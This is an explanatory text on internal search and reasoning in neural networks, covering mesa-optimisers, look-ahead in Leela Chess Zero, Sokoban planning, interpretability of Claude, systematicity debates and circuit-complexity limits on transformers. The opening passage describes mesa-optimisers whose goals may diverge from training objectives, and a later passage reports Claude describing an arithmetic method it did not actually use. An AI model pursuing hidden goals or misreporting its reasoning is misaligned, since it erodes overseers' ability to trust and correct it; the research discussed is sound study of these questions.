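A network might search internally, generating possible answers during the forward pass, evaluating them and picking one, though from the outside it is still a fixed mapping f(x). AI safety researchers call a trained model that carries out its own optimisation a mesa-optimiser. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting mesa-optimisers, which is that searching for a good answer can work better than memorising one for each situation when a model has to do well on a wide variety of inputs. The textbook adds that the goal of this search may differ from the training objective, because the two only have to agree on the training data. Its example is humans, who use contraception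 even though evolution selected for leaving offspring.

Millidge thought that powerful internal search would be difficult for current networks, because a forward pass has a fixed length and can't branch. Another reader replied that nobody knows what design a search requires, and that the space of networks without loops is very large. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives some support to the reader's view. It considers finding a route through a graph of points joined by one-way links, and proves that a transformer with k layers (for k of at least 3) can have weights that let it look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead in one pass. That is 3 links with four layers, 5 with five and 129 with ten, so fixed depth does limit the search, but the limit can grow quickly as layers are added.

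Ma and Sojoudi's main construction is a different mixture, in which each written step is amortised and the whole chain is a search. Suppose A links to B and C, C links to D, and the task is to get from A to D. The transformer writes one point per forward pass. From A it writes B, which is a dead end, so it writes A again to go back, then C, then D. Each pass only has to find a link from the current point to one not yet in the text, or step back if there is none. No single pass works out the route, but together the passes and the text carry out depth-first search, which follows a path until it fails and then returns to the last untried turning. Two layers are enough for this, and Ma and Sojoudi prove that, with suitably chosen training examples, a continuous version of gradient descent finds weights that also work on new graphs.

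Chain of thought in a language model can work in the same way. Calling the model's inference amortised is then correct for each token but misleading for the answer as a whole. The definition of inference should therefore apply to the whole system working on a problem, including what it writes down.

### Look-ahead and planning in games

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it searches internally. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as a future move, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the information counts as a feature only if the network also uses it. To test that, researchers change the activity and observe what happens to the output.

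Jenner and colleagues did both with Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. They studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when choosing each move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not.

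For each puzzle, they ran Leela on the real position and on a slightly altered one that called for a different move. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the real one. In layer 10, doing this to the square of White's follow-up move (h4 in the puzzle above) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

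Leela's choice on these puzzles therefore depends on a representation of a move that it has not yet made. The sample was favourable, since the researchers looked for positions that require look-ahead and in which Leela succeeded. Following one good line is also less than a full search, which compares alternatives. However, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits Leela learned in training can override its look-ahead, so a network can contain a working inference procedure and still choose an answer based on habit.

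The evidence for a complete planning process is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers had given it neither a search program nor a component for predicting the results of moves. The network was recurrent, meaning it fed its internal state back into itself, and it did this three times for each move.

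Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would represent, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Simple probes could detect this in the network, along with the player's future path. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the plans became more accurate. The plans and the ability to benefit from extra time appeared together during training.

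The researchers then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and changed the network's activity to represent the long route as the plan. When they edited the player's path, the network solved the level by the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar strength. When they edited the path of a box, the success rates were between 56% and 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

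This network meets a demanding standard for direct inference. It forms candidate plans, revises them based on their consequences and does better with more time on the same case. Gradient descent produced all of this from a reward for solving levels, though the network's design helped. Its internal state had the same grid layout as Sokoban, and recurrence let it refine a plan repeatedly. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

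### Inference inside language models

Language models are the more important case, and the evidence there is less complete. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, and also a chain in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which the memorised link would not have produced. The model joined two known facts in a single forward pass to reach a conclusion about a case, which meets the definition of an inference, although a very short one.

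The same model plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. Across 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a final word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

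These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. The examples are good evidence that training can produce such mechanisms, but they do not show how often a model relies on them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies a stricter test, requiring that a representation of a future word both cause the model to produce that word and shape the words before it to fit. Predicting the word with a probe is not enough, since a probe could also predict the output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can detect from places in the network where changing that information alters what the model writes.

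Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of open models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its features for the planned word made it less accurate in these cases, and amplifying those features when it had failed often corrected the error. On rhyming couplets, the larger models chose a rhyme in advance, but there was little sign that they adapted the rest of the line to it.

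Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately in each kind of task where planning lowers the loss enough to be worth the capacity. They also suggest that pretraining encourages planning only weakly, because under teacher forcing a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives the correct "an", whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. If they are right, the Qwen results may understate what later training can produce. A model with 14 billion weights is also small by 2026 standards.

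Some evidence suggests that models do not plan the whole solution to longer problems internally. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that probes on models writing a chain of thought can sometimes detect the gist of the final answer early, but become precise only near the end. We would expect this if much of the inference takes place through the text, as in the route-finding example. A model that already had the full solution internally would gain little by writing out the steps.

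A result from July 2026 suggests that language models may also have developed an internal division between automatic and deliberate processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies representations that a model is ready to put into words. The model can keep them active on request, use them for intermediate steps of reasoning that it does not write out, and pass them on to many different computations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the small part of their brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison is about function and leaves open whether models are conscious. The result matters for inference because a model can use the same intermediate result for many purposes, which it could not do if it had learned a separate shortcut for each question.

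### Bengio's proposal

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, believes that scaling alone will not close the gap between AI and human reasoning. People can select relevant pieces of knowledge and combine them into an explanation or a plan. Bengio argues that text generators learn to predict the next word instead of building a structure that represents concepts and how they relate. He connects this with their need for enormous numbers of examples and their confidence in wrong answers.

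Bengio has proposed separating a world model, which represents how things work, from an inference machine, which uses that knowledge to answer questions. Language models mix the two together in their weights. In the notation above, the world model supplies the score s(y; x) and the inference machine is a mapping f(x) to answers with high scores. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but playing well takes millions of weights. A compact world model could be learned from limited data without much risk of memorising accidental patterns. It could then generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine and check its answers.

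Bengio favours generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for the inference machine. These build an answer piece by piece, for instance by adding one concept or relation at a time to a graph. They are trained to produce each complete answer with a probability proportional to its score. If three explanations of a noise in the attic score 6, 3 and 1, the network should propose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system that always gave the top-scoring explanation would not show how uncertain that explanation is.

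Ordinary training arguably already produces both parts. The Sokoban network learned to predict the effects of its pushes and learned a procedure that uses those predictions to find a route. Claude has facts about states and capitals and a way to combine them, and replacing one fact changes the conclusion accordingly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly implements the proposed division of labour, since an automatic checker scores the answers and the model learns to find ones that pass. Bengio's description of text generators as trained simply to predict the next word is no longer accurate for models trained this way.

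Training has not produced a clean separation, which makes the system's answers harder to check. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. Its explanation and its calculation came from different things it had learned. In a system with an explicit world model, engineers could check an answer against that model instead of relying on the system's own account. This argument concerns reliability and efficient use of data, and it does not count against gradient descent, which would also train the GFlowNets.

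## Variables, rules and recombination

Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Austin from Dallas by combining two specific facts. Applying a general rule, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent" or Constantin's "all men are mortal", also requires variable binding, because the reasoner must track who fills each role.

Suppose a network represents Ann as (1, 0) and Bob as (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up the people in it. "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" both become (1, 1), which doesn't record who loves whom. If the network instead uses two numbers for the lover and two for the beloved, the sentences become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The last two numbers then show who is loved in both sentences, and would do so for a third person too.

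### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument against neural networks on sentences like these. They pointed out that some mental abilities come together: whoever can think "Ann loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Ann". They called this systematicity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody can think that Ann loves Bob but is unable to think that Bob loves Ann.
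2. Symbols explain why. If a thought is a structure made of reusable parts (Ann, Bob, loves), a mind that can build one of these thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.
3. A neural network either has structured representations of this kind, with processes that respond to the structure, or it does not.
4. If it does not, nothing about its design guarantees systematicity. It could have a unit for "Ann loves Bob" and none for "Bob loves Ann".
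5. If it does, it is a symbol system that happens to run on a network. Describing the network is then like describing a computer's circuits, and does not give us a rival theory of thought.
6. So neural networks either fail to explain human thought or merely implement a symbol system.

The word "merely" matters in psychology, where the dispute was about which theory explains the mind, but much less in AI, because a network that implements a symbol system can reason as well as any other symbol system. The dilemma counts against gradient descent only if we also assume that training will not find such a network unless someone builds the symbols in.

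### Built in or learned

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has defended a version of that premise since the 1990s. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he explains the necessary machinery with the equation x = y + 2. The letters are variables, assigning y the value 5 is binding, and adding 2 to whatever value y has is an operation. Marcus sorts network models into "implementational" ones, which contain something that corresponds to variables and operations, and "eliminative" ones, which do not. He reviewed the models of the time and found that the ones that captured the facts about human language were implementational.

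Marcus also argued that a rule extends freely to new cases, whereas the networks he studied needed large samples just to approximate one. In an example of the kind he used, a simple network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the weight from the last input to the last output always multiplies a zero. Its gradient is zero, so it stays near its small starting value. Given 0111, the trained network outputs 0110, but a person would have concluded that the output equals the input. Because each output digit has its own weights, nothing the network learns about copying the first three digits carries over to the fourth.

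Marcus's remedy is a hybrid, now usually called neurosymbolic AI, in which a learned network handles perception and a hand-built symbolic system does much of the reasoning about abstract knowledge. His essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes the two parts as complementary because networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems do the reverse.

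LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning replied to Marcus in the magazine Noema when the image generator DALL-E 2 was new. They agree with him that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they deny that engineers have to build this ability in. In their view, symbols are mainly a cultural invention that people learn to use, as children learn to carry digits in a sum, and a network can also learn to use them from examples.

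Browning and LeCun admit that the symbolic reasoning of the systems of the time was unreliable. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel, a failure of binding. On their account, Marcus treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing, and so takes such errors to show that the system isn't doing it at all. If it comes in degrees, a system that partly succeeds at it could still make these errors. They also object to the hybrid on technical grounds. A hand-written module that manipulates discrete symbols is not differentiable, meaning that its output does not change smoothly with its input, so gradient descent has no slope to follow through it.

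Both sides agree that general reasoning needs symbols. They disagree mostly about whether training can find variables and operations on them or a programmer must install them. They also disagree about what would count as finding them. Marcus asks whether parts of the system correspond to variables and operations. Browning and LeCun describe a different goal, which they associate with the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, where the system only has to use symbols correctly, whatever happens inside it. Tests on new combinations are relevant to both views, but answering Marcus's question requires examining the network's internal activity.

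### Recombining commands

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim into a test called SCAN. As Lake and Baroni (2017) describe in *Generalization without Systematicity*, a network reads a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" and has to output the actions, in this case turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Thirteen words combine into 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer. They tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and dominated machine translation at the time. The best accuracy depended heavily on how the test commands differed from the training commands:

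- For a random fifth of the commands, it was 99.8%.
- For commands that require 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22, it was 20.8%.
- For combinations with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself, it was 90.3%.
- For combinations with "jump", after training on that command only by itself, it was 1.2%.

"Turn left" was easier because turning left is also part of the answer to "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had seen how that action fits into longer sequences. They had seen "jump" only on its own, and could carry out "run", "run twice" and "jump", but not "jump twice". Adding 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. This gradual improvement is roughly what Marcus would have predicted, since a learner with a rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples of jumping.

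Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" test may be too opaque, because the networks had little evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went further and argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up study that only rearranged familiar words found considerably more systematic behaviour, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

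Several years later, the same two researchers changed the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language whose rules were randomly generated. The prompt contained 14 examples from the language, and the transformer had to carry out new instructions in it. A word that stood for a colour in one episode could mean "repeat" in another, so the network could lower its loss only by learning to work out each word's meaning from the examples and use it in new combinations.

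They then froze the network's weights and compared its answers with those of 25 people. In the test language, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for "three times", so the answer to "dax fep" would be three red circles. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The scores are close partly because the researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the training data at about the rate people made them. When the network gave its most probable answers instead of sampling, the best of ten training runs made no errors. The human result is a mild problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise, because people are less systematic than it suggests.

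On SCAN's "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the commands wrong. A version of the new training that kept changing the meanings of SCAN's words cut the error rate to 0.22%. Gradient descent can therefore train a standard network to handle a new verb systematically, if the training data reward doing so. But the network still failed on all of SCAN's longer sequences, and on every sentence with a new kind of structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the combinations are new.

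Programmers wrote the rules that generated the episodes, and a defender of built-in symbols could object to this, but those rules never became part of the network. Ordinary text also contains many passages that introduce an unfamiliar word and then use it, so pretraining may reward the same skill, though less directly.

### Chaining two facts

In the 2023 experiment the prompt supplied the meaning of every word. Combining facts stored in a network's weights is harder, at least if the network has to answer without writing out the steps. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts similar in form to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained transformers from scratch on these and on many two-step facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The network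 learned 5% of the single facts only individually and never saw them used in a two-step fact.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had got at most 9.2% of new combinations of familiar facts right. The researchers kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps its accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. On combinations of the facts the researchers had kept apart, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

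Wang and colleagues explain the delayed success by comparing how much the network has to store. In one version of the experiment, the training data included 273,600 two-step facts. A network that memorises everything must store these and the 40,000 single facts, or about 314,000 facts. A network that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000. Both solutions fit the data, but engineers usually train with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less in the long run. With stronger weight decay, the network succeeded sooner.

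The need for two copies also explains the failure. To find where each lookup happens, the researchers copied internal states from one run into another, as Jenner and colleagues had done with Leela. The lower layers found the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example), and the upper layers then looked up the fact about her. The upper layers have their own weights, so they need their own copy of that fact. But training stores a fact there only if it has served as the second step of a two-step fact, and the facts kept apart never had. As when the network copied binary digits, one part had learned something that another part could not use.

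Two results support this explanation. In a task that asked which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute such as age, the network could look up both values in the same layers, and it did generalise to the facts kept apart. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, the network also began to combine those facts in the original task, though this took much longer than for familiar facts.

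Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, developed the idea by running a single block of four layers several times in each forward pass. With one run of the block, accuracy on the facts kept apart stayed at zero. With two runs, the network learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four runs, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two runs of the block, never learned to combine them. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that such looped transformers are still far from perfect at combining facts this way, particularly outside the training distribution. Looping adds shared weights to the network's design rather than symbols, and gradient descent trains those weights in the usual way.

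Large language models show a similar weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after being taught invented facts, failed to combine two of them without writing out the steps. They could do so when one of the two was a real fact they already knew.

Models have become much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right when a meaningless count from 1 to 300 followed each question, and 46% and 18% without the count. Greenblatt notes a small chance that undisclosed reasoning inflated the Gemini results.

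Real facts may be easier because text mentions them in many different contexts, which would make a network more likely to store them in more than one place. Chain of thought avoids the difficulty because once a model has written "Michelle", its next forward pass starts again from the lowest layer and can look up any fact about her.

### What training builds inside the network

A variable's value can change with every problem, unlike a fact about Michelle. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on 450,000 short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The network had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. To find w, it had to go back through j and k to reach 2. The programs required up to four such steps and also contained irrelevant chains of assignments.

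The ability appeared in three stages:

- At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right.
- It then jumped to 56% by using a shortcut, which was to answer with the digit on the first line or, failing that, the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program.
- Much later it learned to follow the chain, and finished with more than 99.9% correct.

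The three stages appeared in all six training runs, each with a different random start. A separate network, trained without a tenth of the possible letter-digit pairs, did about as well as the original.

To test causation, Wu and colleagues ran the network on two programs that differed only in the digit at the start of a chain, then copied internal activity between the runs. This let them follow the value along the chain line by line. They also identified 10 directions in the network's internal activity that represent digits and 26 that represent variable names. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87.08%. The network thus represents a variable's name separately from its value, much as a computer's memory separates an address from its contents.

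Like Leela, the network uses both a systematic procedure and a shortcut, which it kept after learning the procedure. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the network remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, though it had trained on chains of at most four. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell faster as chains grew longer, and it dropped sharply in programs much shorter or longer than those in training.

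That network had trained only on variable assignments. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for something similar in Llama3-70B, an ordinary language model. They showed it two examples of a pattern, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", and asked it to complete a third that began "wolf paper". The pattern was either ABA, as here, or ABB. They chose the words at random, so associations between particular words were no help. The model was right 95% of the time. Marcus and colleagues had used this kind of rule in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

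Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms that run in parallel. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that together carry out the task:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in each example and label each word by its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the pattern of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
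3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

The researchers tested causation by copying the output of individual heads between paired prompts. In the first kind of pair, the same word had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. If a head carries the role, copying its output should switch the model's answer to the one that fits the other pattern, and this happened with the abstraction and induction heads. The second kind of pair kept the pattern but swapped the words, and the researchers used it to identify the retrieval heads.

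In the second, they switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of them to lower the probability as much.

The rule in this experiment was very simple. The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also contained some information about the particular words. This might explain why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

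These results support Browning and LeCun on the main point, since the networks learned variables and operations that no programmer had installed. Yang and colleagues observe that the results also support the older claim that reasoning needs some form of symbol processing. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, these networks implement a symbol system, at least approximately.

Marcus could reply that the transformer's design already provided part of the solution. Attention compares positions, using one set of numbers to find a position and another for the information it takes from there. This resembles looking up the contents of a memory address. It is an advantage over the networks of the 1990s, but a very general one. Attention comes with no rules or symbols, and gradient descent determines what each head looks for and retrieves.

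### Models that write and run code

A language model can also leave symbol manipulation to another program. Asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, it can write code that assigns them to variables a and b and multiplies them, and an interpreter then calculates the exact product. The interpreter has the variables, binding and operations that Marcus asked for, and people wrote it by hand.

Marcus thinks such systems prove him right. In an April 2026 newsletter, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he calls Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "plainly neurosymbolic", though he considers its symbolic code a mess. In a post on X on May 12, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code, and called its success a "complete vindication" of what he had said since 2001. He also denies that he ever wanted to discard deep learning. In another post,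 he says he had always argued for supplementing it, and he counts code interpreters and tool use as supplements. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that hybrids are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

A model with an interpreter fits Marcus's definition of a neurosymbolic system. He can fairly claim that developers got better results by adding hand-written symbolic tools than the network alone would have given, and that "scaling is all you need" is a poor description of what they did. The number of lines of code is weak evidence, however, because Marcus wrote in 2018 that every line of computer code describes operations over variables. By that measure, the software that trains any neural network is symbolic too. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as semantics the question of whether such code makes a system a hybrid.

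In 2018, Marcus proposed a division of labour in which the network mainly classifies what it perceives and symbolic machinery has the vital role in abstract reasoning. In a coding agent, however, the network decides how to approach the problem, chooses the variables, writes the program and works out what went wrong when it fails. The interpreter carries out the instructions exactly but does not help choose them. To write a correct program, the network must also keep track of what each variable stands for. Browning and LeCun can therefore claim that the model has learned to use symbols, and that the interpreter helps it as a calculator helps a mathematician.

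Their technical objection to hybrids matters less than they expected. Gradients can't pass through an interpreter, but reinforcement learning doesn't need them to. The model writes code as ordinary tokens, the interpreter returns a result as text, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Gradient descent can therefore train a network to use a symbolic tool that isn't differentiable.

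If a model can solve a problem only with an interpreter, its success is not evidence that training alone could have produced the whole ability, because part of the ability comes from the people who wrote the interpreter. The networks that Wu and Yang and their colleagues studied had no interpreter, so whatever they could do with variables came from training and the design of the transformer.

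## What a network can compute in one pass and in many steps

The two-fact questions in the previous section needed two steps, the second of which used the result of the first. The chains of assignments that Wu and colleagues used needed a few more. Longer problems run into a limit on how many such dependent steps a network can do in one forward pass, whatever its weights, because the pass goes through a fixed number of layers and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced.

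A network can compute more than one step per layer, because each layer works on every position in the text at once. In Ma and Sojoudi's route-finding transformer, for example, each extra layer roughly doubled how far ahead the network could search. Complexity theorists have worked out the limits of such shortcuts.

### Threshold circuits

A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if enough of them are "yes". TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The circuit's depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, must also stay within a fixed limit, however long the input is.

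Circuits of fixed depth can still compute a good deal. For example, two layers of gates can decide whether an odd number of switches are on. The first layer tests whether at least one is on, at least two, at least three and so on. A final gate adds these answers with alternating signs, counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0. With three switches on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. A hundred switches need a hundred gates in the first layer, but the depth stays at two. Multiplying and sorting long lists of digits are also in TC⁰.

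Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer stays within this class. They assume that the numbers inside the network have at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the text and c is a constant. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit of constant depth, so the depth of the whole circuit does not grow with the length of the text. A transformer with d layers becomes a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where a is the constant depth needed to add up n numbers.

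The theorem gives only an upper bound. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists as a conjecture that ordinary transformers cannot solve some problems in TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can compute everything in TC⁰ if enough blank tokens follow the input. The extra positions give it more room to work in parallel, but they do not make it deeper. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better on Greenblatt's questions when a meaningless count followed them.

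### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps pairs of positions:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap positions 1 and 2: B A C D E
- Swap positions 2 and 3: B C A D E
- Swap positions 1 and 4: D C A B E
- Swap positions 3 and 5: D C E B A

Cup A ends in position 5. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended in position 2, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine where the cup ends. With only two cups, counting would be enough, because the cups have changed places exactly when the number of swaps is odd.

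Following the cups one swap at a time takes 1,024 dependent steps for 1,024 swaps, but combining the swaps in pairs takes only ten rounds. Any two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five positions, and there are only 120 rearrangements, so a table with 120 × 120 entries gives the combined effect of any two. The first round turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, the second turns those into 256, and the tenth leaves one. These combinations form a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. That places the problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve when each gate has only two inputs. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same tree to analyse a puzzle about tracing lines.

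TC⁰ doesn't allow depth to grow, even logarithmically. Complexity theorists doubt that any method can track the cups without this growth, because David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. This is because a series of swaps can represent logical operations. Let X be a series of swaps that rearranges the cups if statement P is true and leaves them alone if P is false, and let Y do the same for statement Q. We then perform X, perform Y, undo X, and undo Y. If P is false, X and its reversal do nothing, and undoing Y cancels Y. The cups also return to their original order if Q is false. If both are true, the cups can end up rearranged, because the order of the swaps matters. The whole series therefore represents "P and Q", and we can use it within a longer series. With five cups, this nesting works to any depth, but with four or fewer it eventually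 stops rearranging the cups, and constant-depth circuits can track them.

If one pass could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ would equal NC¹. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives evaluating true-or-false formulas as another task that one pass cannot do if, as conjectured, the two classes differ.

### The conjecture after autumn 2026

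Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and conjectures of this kind deserve less trust than they did a year ago. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

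No one seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ during the autumn of 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, and none of the headings concerns these two classes. In late November OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, was more hopeful in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) and felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the question about the cups, since TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie inside P.

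The limit can be proved without a conjecture under a stricter assumption. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* cites a 2025 theorem for networks whose numbers have a constant number of bits and are rounded after every operation. Such networks stay within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits use "and" and "or" gates instead of thresholds. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long input has an odd or even number of 1s, so these networks could not keep track of even two cups indefinitely. It is unclear which assumption better describes real models. Their arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, often 16, but 16 bits are enough to count to 65,536, which covers many of the texts they process.

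Both theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not show that a particular large model fails at a particular length. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million, so a network with a hundred layers probably has enough depth to track the cups through any realistic number of swaps. The depth limit matters much more for computations whose steps nobody knows how to combine. For example, some websites protect a password by scrambling it 100,000 times, each time scrambling the previous result. No known shortcut would let a hundred-layer network do this in one pass.

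### What written steps add

Chain of thought makes the cup problem easy. The model writes down the arrangement after each swap, so each pass only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, then apply the swap. The depth of a single pass no longer has to grow with the number of swaps.

A very short chain adds no computational power in this sense. Suppose a model writes only 20 symbols, each 0 or 1. There are about a million possible chains, and a wide enough circuit could check them all at once and keep the one in which every symbol is what the model would have written next. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the number of possible chains grows like a fixed power of the input length, and TC⁰ allows circuits of that size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses a lemma of this kind to show that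 a limited number of written steps leaves a TC⁰ model inside TC⁰.

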